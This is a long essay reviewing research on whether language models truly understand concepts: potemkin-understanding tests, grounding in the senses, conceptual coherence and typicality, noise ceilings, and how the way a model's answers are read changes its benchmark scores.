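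The two tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most about their own examples, yet they had the lowest and third-lowest rates of unexpected grades on the MMLU test. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely contradicted itself about its examples but gave unexpected grades 43% of the time on the MMLU test. If both tests measured the same general incoherence, their rankings should agree more closely. Some models may accept almost any plausible answer, which would cause the most errors when the answers contain planted mistakes.

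### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on their questions. They judged from examples that the tasks weren't too hard, and published a selection of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Such a selection can't show how often people would fail.

The missing comparison affects the theory as well as the numbers. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply. If such students are common, F_h contains interpretations that get the definition right and the examples wrong, so the definition isn't a keystone even for people. A model that can define a haiku but not complete one would then resemble those students. The claim that its mistakes are *inhuman* would have to rest on stranger combinations of right and wrong answers, such as GPT-4o's rhyme, where the model made an error that it recognised when asked.

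Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. To generate an example, a model might have to fill a table of nine outcomes with payoffs that were all different, so that a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal. An economics student could easily make a mistake on this without scratch paper. The classification results are harder to explain this way, because the model only had to recognise an example of something it had just defined. Still, calling 28% a measure of lost understanding would be misleading without knowing what people would score.

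Other comparisons with people give mixed results. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do, and finds that it overestimated people and underestimated models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers changed one word in short causal problems, which changed the right answer. People and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes. In a problem about soup, for example, both tended to miss that the soup would get colder. These results suggest that models share more of our mistakes than the potemkin argument assumes.

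*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence that models can succeed without understanding. It tested people and models, including OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers asked for both the rule and the answer. About 7% of people's correct answers rested on a wrong rule or one the puzzle's designers had not intended. The models used the intended ideas much less often than people did, so a correct grid was better evidence of understanding when it came from a person, as Mancoridis and colleagues would predict. The models also sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid.

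The correct answers in the potemkin study are open to dispute too, especially for the biases. In one Reddit post, a nineteen-year-old man worries because his girlfriend hides her phone from him and says little about herself. Models had to judge whether he shows naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that other people have selfish motives. Three psychologists decided the answer to each such question by majority vote, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist was marked wrong. This may partly explain why classification errors were highest for biases. For the literary techniques, the researchers graded the generated and edited examples themselves.

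Grading can go wrong even when questions have exact answers. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After researchers corrected faulty questions in one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. Such a large change, though in a different benchmark, is a reason for a second group to check the potemkin study's labels.

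The models Mancoridis and colleagues tested are all old now, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on models released in 2026. The only hint of how results might be changing is the study's comparison of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1. DeepSeek built both from the same base model but trained R1 to reason at length before it answers. R1 contradicted itself 2% of the time, against about 7% for V3, and classified examples slightly better, but it was no better at generating examples and clearly worse at editing them. Other models trained to reason may show a different pattern, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

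### An empty front or a divided model?

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept that a model can explain a concept without being able to use it. But they reject the comparison with a fake village, because GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognised its own error, so its explanation was more than a facade. They think models are "polyphonic", meaning that many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and that different ones may handle explaining a task and doing it.

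When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is roughly 92, and another computes that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude says it added the ones, carried the one, and added the tens, as taught in school. This is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the model did. We would normally expect a person's explanation to reflect how they got the answer.

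On this view, a failure can have several causes. The model may lack the right mechanism, fail to use it, apply it to a garbled version of the problem, or have other mechanisms that outweigh it. Researchers found the last of these in models that were balancing parentheses, and they raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the reliable mechanisms. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin study, had earlier helped train a small model on the turns that taxis take in Manhattan. The model made errors when the researchers forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the model and traced the errors to the mechanism that placed the taxi on it.

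The taxi case shows that inferring from a failure that a model has no concept at all is risky. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had a sound mechanism for rhyming, and Queloz and Beckmann say that its behaviour alone can't establish whether it did. Their account strengthens the central point about exams. If explaining and doing depend on separate mechanisms, then a correct explanation is weak evidence that a model can do the task, whatever we call the result. For someone relying on the model, a sound mechanism that other mechanisms outweigh may be no more useful than a missing one.

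### Remembered answers and other shortcuts

A model can also pass an exam because it has seen the questions before. In the terms used above, its interpretation would agree with f\* on the keystone because the keystone was in its training text, but could be almost anything elsewhere. Examiners keep papers secret to stop pupils from cheating in this way, but developers train models on so much of the internet that few published questions are new to them.

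Definitions are especially easy to remember because the web contains so many of them. A model could therefore score 94.2% on definitions, such as that of a haiku, largely by recall. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against recall in part of the classification task by using poems from competitions held after each model's training data ended. The drop from defining to classifying fits the idea that the models recalled the definitions and had to work out the rest, but it would also appear if classifying were simply harder.

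A model can answer correctly without understanding even if it has not seen the exact question. Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences that researchers designed to require common sense. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and someone must get "it" either removed or repaired. The reader has to decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that a model could do this from word statistics, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar shortcut in GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. Swapping in another actor's name often reversed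 its classification.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared a classic reasoning puzzle with a new version that had the same logical structure. In the model's reasoning mode, simulated participants mostly agreed on an answer to the classic version even when they couldn't see each other's answers, as one would expect if each had recalled a familiar solution. On the new version, they still agreed, but mostly on wrong answers. These results are consistent with recall but don't prove it, because the new wording may have made the puzzle harder in other ways.

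Memorization can distort predictions about people as well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't simulate people's responses to new situations too far from the models' training data. If that is right, closely matching the results of a famous experiment is weak evidence that a model understands people, since those results may be in its training data. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves it to a red one and then rearranges the containers. The researchers asked GPT-5 how average participants would answer when asked where Alice will look.

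GPT-5 predicted that 80 to 85% of people would choose the blue container, but 59 to 71% did. It cited research findings, such as that 80 to 90% of people choose the original container, in 46 to 62% of its reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers). It seems to have applied a remembered result to a case where people behave differently. But in 15 to 21% of the traces, it also mentioned the correct reason for the lower figures, which is that people's own knowledge of where the violin is affects their predictions about Alice.

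## The case that models have concepts organised differently from ours

A third view is that models have concepts, and use them to sort things and make predictions, but that these concepts differ from ours. They may lack some of the content of human concepts, such as the smell of a flower, or they may have much the same content but organise it for another purpose. Either difference can occur without the other. Someone born without a sense of smell lacks part of the usual concept of a flower but may still sort flowers as everyone else does. A florist and a botanist may know the same facts about tulips, but the florist groups them with other spring flowers and the botanist with lilies. Training a model on images or sounds might supply missing content, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the model organises its concepts.

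### What text leaves out

The argument about missing content concerns grounding. People learn "flower" partly by smelling roses and picking daisies, and theories of grounded cognition hold that such experiences are part of the concept. A text-only model has only what people wrote down, though it can still learn a lot from that. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* explains the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a learner can infer part of a word's meaning from the words around it. *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?* (Connell and Lynott, 2024) describes how text also connects words that merely share a theme, as the story of Newton's discovery connects "apple" with "gravity". But people rarely write about some parts of physical experience, such as how their fingers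 move when they pick a daisy.

Studies of people born blind found that they represent colours much as sighted people do, so people can learn a good deal about a missing sense from language. But blind people can also touch, smell and move, which may help them work out what things look like. A text-only model can do none of these, so it is a better test of what can be learned from language alone.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts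 of the body.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, querying the two GPT models in May and June 2023. They kept the instructions close to those that people had received, but changed the wording about the senses. When they asked how much the model experienced a word through its senses, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

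Here are six of the 18 dimensions, phrased as questions about "flower". The numbers are rank correlations with average human ratings across all the words, so a high value means the model puts words in nearly the same order as people.

| Dimension | Question about "flower" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | How good or bad is it? | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | How exciting or calming is it? | 0.64 | 0.64 |
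| Concreteness | How concrete or abstract is it? | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | How easy is it to imagine? | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | How much do people experience it by seeing? | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | How much do people experience it through actions of the legs? | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Some of these figures come from the first version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). In that version, GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 on the seven non-sensory dimensions and 0.57 on the eleven sensory and motor ones, compared with 0.64 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. The ratings for "flower" followed this pattern. Both models came close to people on its emotional qualities and on how easily it can be pictured, but differed more on how people sense it and what they do with it. Models can easily learn from text that flowers are pleasant, because people often write that they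 are.

But the division between sensory and non-sensory dimensions isn't sharp. GPT-3.5 did even worse on imageability than on leg actions, although the researchers classed imageability as non-sensory.

The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no clear evidence of this for GPT-4 on any of the non-sensory dimensions, on four of the six senses, or on actions of the hands and head. GPT-4 did agree less on hearing, smell, and actions of the legs, mouth and torso. The other three models agreed less on all six senses and every part of the body.

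Another analysis combined the ratings to see which words a model treats as alike. Judged by smell alone, "pasta" might be close to "roses", but judged by all the senses together, it should be closer to "noodles". The two GPT models agreed with people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory dimensions (about 0.02 lower), but less well on movement (about 0.21 lower). For the two Google models, agreement was about 0.23 lower on both the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people write about movements less often, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

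### What images added

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone. If images supply missing content, the models trained on them should improve most on qualities related to sight. To test this, Xu, Peng and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each dimension with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability but only 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for about 70% of the variation across dimensions in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. The improvement extended to touch, which makes sense because photographs contain some information about how things feel, such as the thorns on a rose.

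The first version of the study also repeated the GPT analysis with other dimensions in place of sight, and the pattern became weaker. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an accident of the method, but this check doesn't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI published little about how it trained either model. GPT-4 also caught up with individual people on taste, which has almost nothing to do with sight.

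The researchers report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent open model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this to support their conclusion that models capture non-sensory meaning well but struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model. If it can match GPT-4, better learning from text may explain much of the improvement they link to images.

### The words children learn first

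If models lack bodily content, the problem should be easiest to see in the words young children learn, many of which name things they hold, eat or climb on. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) collected ratings of 695 such English words on 21 features from two sizes of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They averaged ten ratings from each model for every word and feature.

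All four models' ratings of how easily a person can physically interact with a thing correlated above 0.82 with people's, although this feature seems to depend on having a body and the Llama models had learned only from text. Correlations were also above 0.82 for concreteness and imageability. Agreement was poor on actions of the head, on iconicity (how much a word's sound resembles its meaning, as in "zigzag"), and on arousal, where correlations were below 0.45 even though arousal has no direct connection with any one sense.

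These results don't fit a simple division between bodily and non-bodily content. Knowing that a person can pick up a cup may require much less than knowing which muscles the action uses, since people often write about the first and hardly ever about the second. The poor result on arousal may partly reflect inconsistency in the human ratings. When Xu, Peng and colleagues tested their models on a second set of human arousal ratings, GPT-4's correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.43 and Gemini's from 0.66 to 0.15. But the average human ratings in the two sets correlated at only about 0.6, compared with over 0.9 for valence, so a model couldn't agree closely with both.

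The models differed most from people on function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. People find "of" and "because" more abstract than "in" and "more", but the models rated all such words as highly abstract. This looks more like a general rule applied too uniformly than like missing sensory content. The models may show a similar tendency in ratings related to age. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and the models' ratings reproduce this trend, but Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* quotes the researchers as saying that some models exaggerate such relationships.

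The smaller GPT-4o model ordered words by how easy it is to physically interact with the things they name, much as people did (a correlation of 0.83), but it spread its ratings differently over the scale. A researcher who used the model in place of human raters would get roughly the right order but could be misled about how far apart two words are.

### Would more senses or more data help?

The simplest prediction of the missing-content claim is that each new sense should improve the related ratings. For the reasons above, the evidence on images fits this only loosely. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, models trained on images matched people's arrangement of objects slightly less well than comparable text-only models did. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on audio as well as text and images, yet its iconicity ratings still agreed poorly with people's. Training on many voices may not teach a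 model to recognise that "zigzag" sounds like what it means, especially when it answers in writing.

Information about movement is harder to supply, because a video can show someone lifting a box but not how heavy the box feels. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest giving models data from sensors and robots. Neither they nor Hagihara and Miyazawa tested a model trained this way, so its effect on the ratings for movement is unknown.

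More text might also help, since GPT-4 improved on some senses it doesn't have, but this is an inefficient way to learn. A child can learn that a rose smells stronger than a pebble from far less language than GPT-3 was trained on. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read that much text.

Better ratings would also be limited evidence that a model has the full concept. The researchers asked models to predict what *human beings* experience, and knowing about an experience is different from having it. Someone born without a sense of smell could still rate "flower" high for smell and "glass" low, from what other people say. If grounding theorists are right that smelling is part of the concept, that person and a model with perfect ratings would both still lack something. Failing this test is therefore stronger evidence that a concept is incomplete than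 passing is that it is complete.

### Does the arrangement hold from one task to another?

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked whether a model has one arrangement of concepts or several. They chose 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians, and measured their similarity to people in three ways:

- Belgian students had listed features in Dutch for an earlier study, and raters had checked which features applied to which items. Items with many features in common counted as similar.
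- Eighteen people in the United States chose which of two items was more similar to a third, 3,600 times in all.
- Ten people in the United States rated all 435 possible pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers placed the items on a map for each task and measured how much of the variation in distances was shared between each pair of maps. The human feature and choice maps shared 96% of the variation, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the choice and rating maps 72%. The human maps were very similar despite the differences in language, country and task. OpenAI's GPT-3 did the same three tasks, and two of Google's FLAN models did the last two. On any one task, the models' answers produced a map fairly close to the human one. But each model's maps from different tasks agreed with each other less than the human maps did.

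Suresh and colleagues propose that people have a conceptual core that stays stable across tasks. But a language model computes its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so it may represent "lizard" differently in a request for features than in a request for a rating. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensory and bodily experience provides this core for concrete things, and that models lack it because they have only context. If so, the missing sensory and bodily content would cause models to organise concepts differently. The study can't confirm this, because it tested no abstract concepts for comparison.

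The human result also has limits. Each human map combined the answers of several people, and different people did each task, so a single person who did all three might be less consistent than the figures suggest. The human maps also mainly separated tools from reptiles, which is an easy distinction to agree on.

These results come from GPT-3, an early model released in 2020. Xu, Zhang and colleagues later found a stable arrangement in newer models, but they never changed the task, so their finding doesn't show whether the arrangement stays the same across tasks. A proper repeat would give a 2026 model all three tasks and test whether its maps agree with one another as well as people's do.

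### Compression and meaning

Even an arrangement that stays stable might serve a different purpose from ours. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, so using it saves a lot of detail. But the saving has a cost, because "bird" doesn't tell you whether the animal can fly. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, argue that models and people strike this balance differently. They measure it with

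L(X, C; β) = I(X; C) + β × D,

where X is the set of items, C is a way of sorting them into groups, and β sets how much the second part counts (the researchers used 1). The first part, called complexity, measures how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is:

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

N is the number of items, n_c is the number in group c, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. The other part, D, is the distortion. It measures how spread out the members of a group are:

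D = (1/N) Σ ‖e_i − ē_c‖².

Here e_i is the model's representation of item i, ē_c is the average representation in that item's group, and the sum runs over all the items. A few large groups give low complexity but high distortion, while many small groups do the opposite. A low L means the grouping balances complexity and distortion efficiently.

Suppose a model represents each item by a single number, with a robin at 0, a penguin at 1, a chair at 4 and a table at 5.

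| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Birds and furniture | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin with chair, penguin with table | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Sorting the items into birds and furniture gives the lowest L, so it is the most efficient of these groupings.

Shani and colleagues took their human categories from three classic studies from the 1970s, two by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how good an example each item is of its category. They compared these data with more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method requires access to a model's internal representations.

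The groups formed from the models' representations had lower L than the human categories, however many groups the researchers used. Shani and colleagues conclude that models' concepts are organised for statistical compression, while people accept less efficient categories in return for richer meaning and more flexible reasoning.

This comparison is less informative than it seems. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that reduces distortion. The human studies recorded categories and ratings but no positions for the items, so measuring the distortion of human categories requires positions from another source, such as a model. A grouping chosen for low distortion will then almost always have less of it than one that people made for other reasons. We would expect this result even if the model used human categories perfectly in conversation.

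L also seems unrelated to what a model can do. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on the MMLU exam questions across 13 models. Gemma 2 9B had the least efficient groups and the highest exam score, at 72%, while Llama 3.1 8B had the most efficient groups and scored 68%. The researchers think this supports their idea that human inefficiency serves other goals. It could equally mean that L is a poor measure of how well any system thinks.

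### Why a robin is a better bird than a penguin

The results on categories don't depend on this measure of efficiency. Shani and colleagues first scored how well the models' groups match human categories such as furniture and fruit, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. At each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55, so the models mostly put chairs with tables and oranges with apples. BERT-large, a model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. The scores for the input layer are harder to interpret, because the paper's main text gives an average of about 0.45 but no model reaches 0.30 in its detailed table.

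People also judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. To look for this in the models, the researchers measured how close the representation of "robin" is to that of "bird", and did the same for the other items. They then correlated the results with people's ratings. These are the correlations at the input layer for some of the models:

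| Model | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (text part) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The large modern models barely reproduce typicality, while word2vec, from 2013, does much better. Shani and colleagues link this to what the models learned to do. Llama and Qwen predict the next word, BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and word2vec learned only to represent words. Among models with similar training data, those like BERT still matched human categories better, but this comparison didn't cover typicality.

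But the input layer is only the list of numbers that a model looks up for a word before any processing. A modern model has dozens of later layers that can work out that penguins are atypical birds. The researchers also tested the layer where each model's categories best matched people's, and most correlations there were even weaker. Both tests measure distances between representations. The researchers didn't ask the models which animal is the better example of a bird. A model can use information that simple distances don't reveal. For example, Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities much better than the distances inside its image encoder did. Measuring distances probably misses much of what Llama 3.1 70B knows about birds, since it's hard to believe that word2vec understands them better.

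More training data of the same kind may not much change how models organise concepts. Shani and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-7B through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with human categories reached about 80% of its final level in the first tenth of training and then rose slowly. When they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched human categories better, which they attributed to the smaller amount of text available in those languages. The match with human typicality judgements stayed weak in all four languages.

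### If behaviour matches, does the arrangement matter?

Philosophers who define understanding by ability would answer no, provided the behaviour matches in every case, including unfamiliar ones. Those who define it by what a system has inside would still care how its concepts are organised, just as they preferred the formula to the table of falling objects. For most practical purposes, the first answer is enough. A parent who asks a chatbot to suggest a bird for a toddler's picture book wants a robin rather than a cassowary, and doesn't care how far apart the model places them.

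Distances between representations matter more when a program uses them directly, as many search tools do to find results without further reasoning by a model. If those representations capture typicality weakly, a search for "bird" might list penguins and ostriches before robins. Shani and colleagues found that the layers best at separating categories were worse at preserving typicality, so designers of these tools may have to choose between the two.

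A model that behaves like people on one task may also fail to do so on another. GPT-3's answers looked fairly humanlike on each task, but they were less consistent across tasks than people's. Results from one task were therefore a weaker guide to the others for GPT-3 than for people.

Models and people should disagree most often about items at the edges of a category. Suppose a park bans vehicles. Nearly everyone would apply the rule to a car, but people may hesitate over an electric scooter or a child's pedal car, and their decision may depend on how closely it resembles a typical vehicle. A model that draws the same broad categories but has a different sense of what is typical would agree with people about the car and might disagree about the scooter. McCloskey and Glucksberg recorded how certain people were that borderline items belonged to a category. Researchers could ask current models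 the same questions and check whether they disagree with people more often on the items people were less certain about.

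## The case that tests misstate what models know

Word2vec appeared to capture which birds are typical better than Llama 3.1 70B did, but the way researchers measured this probably produced the result. Some researchers suspect that many reported failures have similar causes. A score depends on the model, how researchers word the question, how they read the answer, and how reliable the human labels are. So when a model scores below people, that doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the concept.

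### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. A native English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, as comparisons between adults and infants already do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, babies looked longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects that rested on a surface, which suggests that they did know that things fall.

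A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

Firestone describes three ways to test people and machines under equal conditions, using examples from older programs that classify images. One is to give the machine human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a program labels it a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs, the alterations needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

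Researchers can also test people under the same limits as the program. Some programs label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

Researchers can also adapt the task separately for people and programs. People recognise an object in smaller and smaller pieces of a photograph until they abruptly fail. Programs also failed abruptly when the pieces were chosen to suit them, though they had seemed to get worse gradually when tested on pieces chosen to suit people.

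Tests that compare language models with people also often treat the two unequally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that people may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks while models get only the question. It also discusses false-belief tests, which ask what someone who believes something untrue will do. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

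Human scores also depend on test conditions, not only on what people know. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on a set of grid puzzles, warns that its averages describe online workers paid at a particular rate. Bonuses for correct answers or a tighter time limit might have changed those averages. The potemkin study doesn't have even an imperfect human baseline like this one.

Test results can misstate knowledge in both directions. A student might pass by cheating without knowing the material, or know it and fail because of panic. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) criticizes language model researchers for almost always looking for success without knowledge and seldom for failure despite it.

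### Agreeing with people who disagree

Researchers can calculate the noise ceiling from how closely the raters agree. Suppose several experts rate how amused people look in a set of photographs, and the ratings of any two experts correlate at r = 0.30. Suppose also that each rating is the sum of a score the experts share and a random error of that expert's own. Averaging cancels some of the errors, so the mean of n experts is more reliable than one expert:

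R_n = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

For four experts, this gives 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63, which is the correlation we would expect between their mean and the mean of four other experts. Now imagine a perfect predictor that always gives the shared score. Its correlation with human ratings would be the square root of their reliability:

- with the mean of four experts, √0.63 ≈ 0.79
- with one expert, √0.30 ≈ 0.55.

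The noise ceiling for a comparison with the mean is thus 0.79, so a model that reaches 0.70 is close to the highest score possible. The perfect predictor also agrees with each expert far more than two experts agree with each other (0.55 against 0.30), because only the expert's ratings contain errors. Exceeding the agreement between experts is therefore a much weaker claim than being better than the experts. For example, a model that correlated at 0.40 with each expert would exceed that agreement but still fall well short of the possible 0.55.

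Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this with a simulation. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes by the same rule, but with a lot of randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.16 with each other, while the model scored about 0.35 with them. A model loses this advantage if the annotators rely heavily on information that it doesn't have.

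The same thing happens with real people. For *SCRIBE* (2026), 921 people rated how strongly words have certain properties, such as motion for "bus" in a sentence about a bus speeding down a highway. Two people's ratings of a word in a sentence correlated at only about 0.25. The mean rating of four people correlated at 0.37 to 0.39 with one other person's ratings, at 0.56 to 0.59 with the mean of four others, and at 0.56 to 0.62 with the combined ratings of four open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. The models therefore did about as well as a panel of four people, but reached only 75 to 81% of the noise ceiling. Their ratings were also lower than people's on average, a difference that correlations don't measure.

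Noisy labels don't explain every low score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of how safe a place looks had a reliability of 0.138. Averaging several ratings per image raised the ceiling on the model's score to 0.74, but the model still scored well below that.

The calculation also treats disagreement as random error, but much of it can be stable, as it was in the odd-one-out data. If experts differ consistently in what they call amusement, the "shared score" is only an average, and a model can match it without matching any expert's concept.

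A model that scores above the noise ceiling should arouse suspicion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats such a result as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test answers have leaked, or that the model and the ceiling were scored differently.

### The same portraits, read differently

In October 2026, a study of emotion in faces showed how much a result can depend on the way a model's answers are read. EmoNet-Face-HQ, a benchmark from 2025, contains 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (strongest). The benchmark's creators concluded that vision-language models were, on average, not reliably better than guessing. But their main prompt told the model to list exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that detected three emotions had to make up 22 more, and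 any of those that the experts had rated 0 counted against it.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, kept the portraits and the expert ratings but changed how models answered. They measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

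The main results cover the five emotions on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Agreement between two experts was 0.468 on these five, but only 0.202 across all 40 emotions.

They first rescored the benchmark's own results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the prompt that asked for 25 emotions and 0.432 with another prompt that gave worked examples and didn't specify how many emotions to list. Claude 3.7 scored 0.000 even with the second prompt, so asking for a fixed number of emotions can't explain every failure.

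Then they tested eleven open-weight models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model with a written list of ratings, using whichever of two prompts suited it better, and again with 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express elation?" For each question, they read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first words of its answer, and computed

P(yes) = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no")).

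To compare these probabilities with ratings from 0 to 7, they ranked the portraits by P(yes) and matched the ranks to the experts' ratings. If the experts had rated elation 0 in 80% of cases, for instance, the lowest 80% of the probabilities became 0. They fitted this conversion on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, so the ratings used to score a model were never used to fit its conversion. They converted the written ratings the same way.

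With written lists, the eleven models' average agreement with an expert was 0.425, below the 0.468 between two experts. With probabilities, the average rose to 0.553, and every model scored above 0.468. The difference arose because the written lists left out information that the probabilities kept. For one portrait, Gemma 4 12B listed ten emotions but not elation, which three of the four experts had noticed. Its P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but this was higher than for 84% of the portraits.

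Two things had changed at once, so Hallmen and colleagues separated them on 500 of the portraits. They asked the models about one emotion at a time but had them answer with a digit from 0 to 7. They recorded both the digit the model wrote and the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that gave 60% to "0" and 40% to "3" would write 0, but its weighted average would be 1.2.

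| How the models answered | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| One written list for all emotions | 0.41 |
| One digit per emotion, as written | 0.47 |
| One digit per emotion, weighted average | 0.52 |
| Probability of "yes" for each emotion | 0.53 |
| A second expert, for comparison | 0.45 |

About half the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest came from using the probabilities. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit made almost no difference.

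Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, found that most models almost always wrote the rating to which they gave the highest probability. This does not contradict Hallmen and colleagues, who found the extra information in the rest of the probabilities, which are lost when only the most probable rating is kept.

The portrait result is less impressive against a stricter standard, the mean of three experts, which agreed with the fourth at 0.563. Measured the same way, the models averaged 0.543. Only GLM-4.6V-Flash was clearly better than the three-expert mean, and six models were clearly worse. We would expect this from the noise ceiling, since a single noisy expert is fairly easy to beat.

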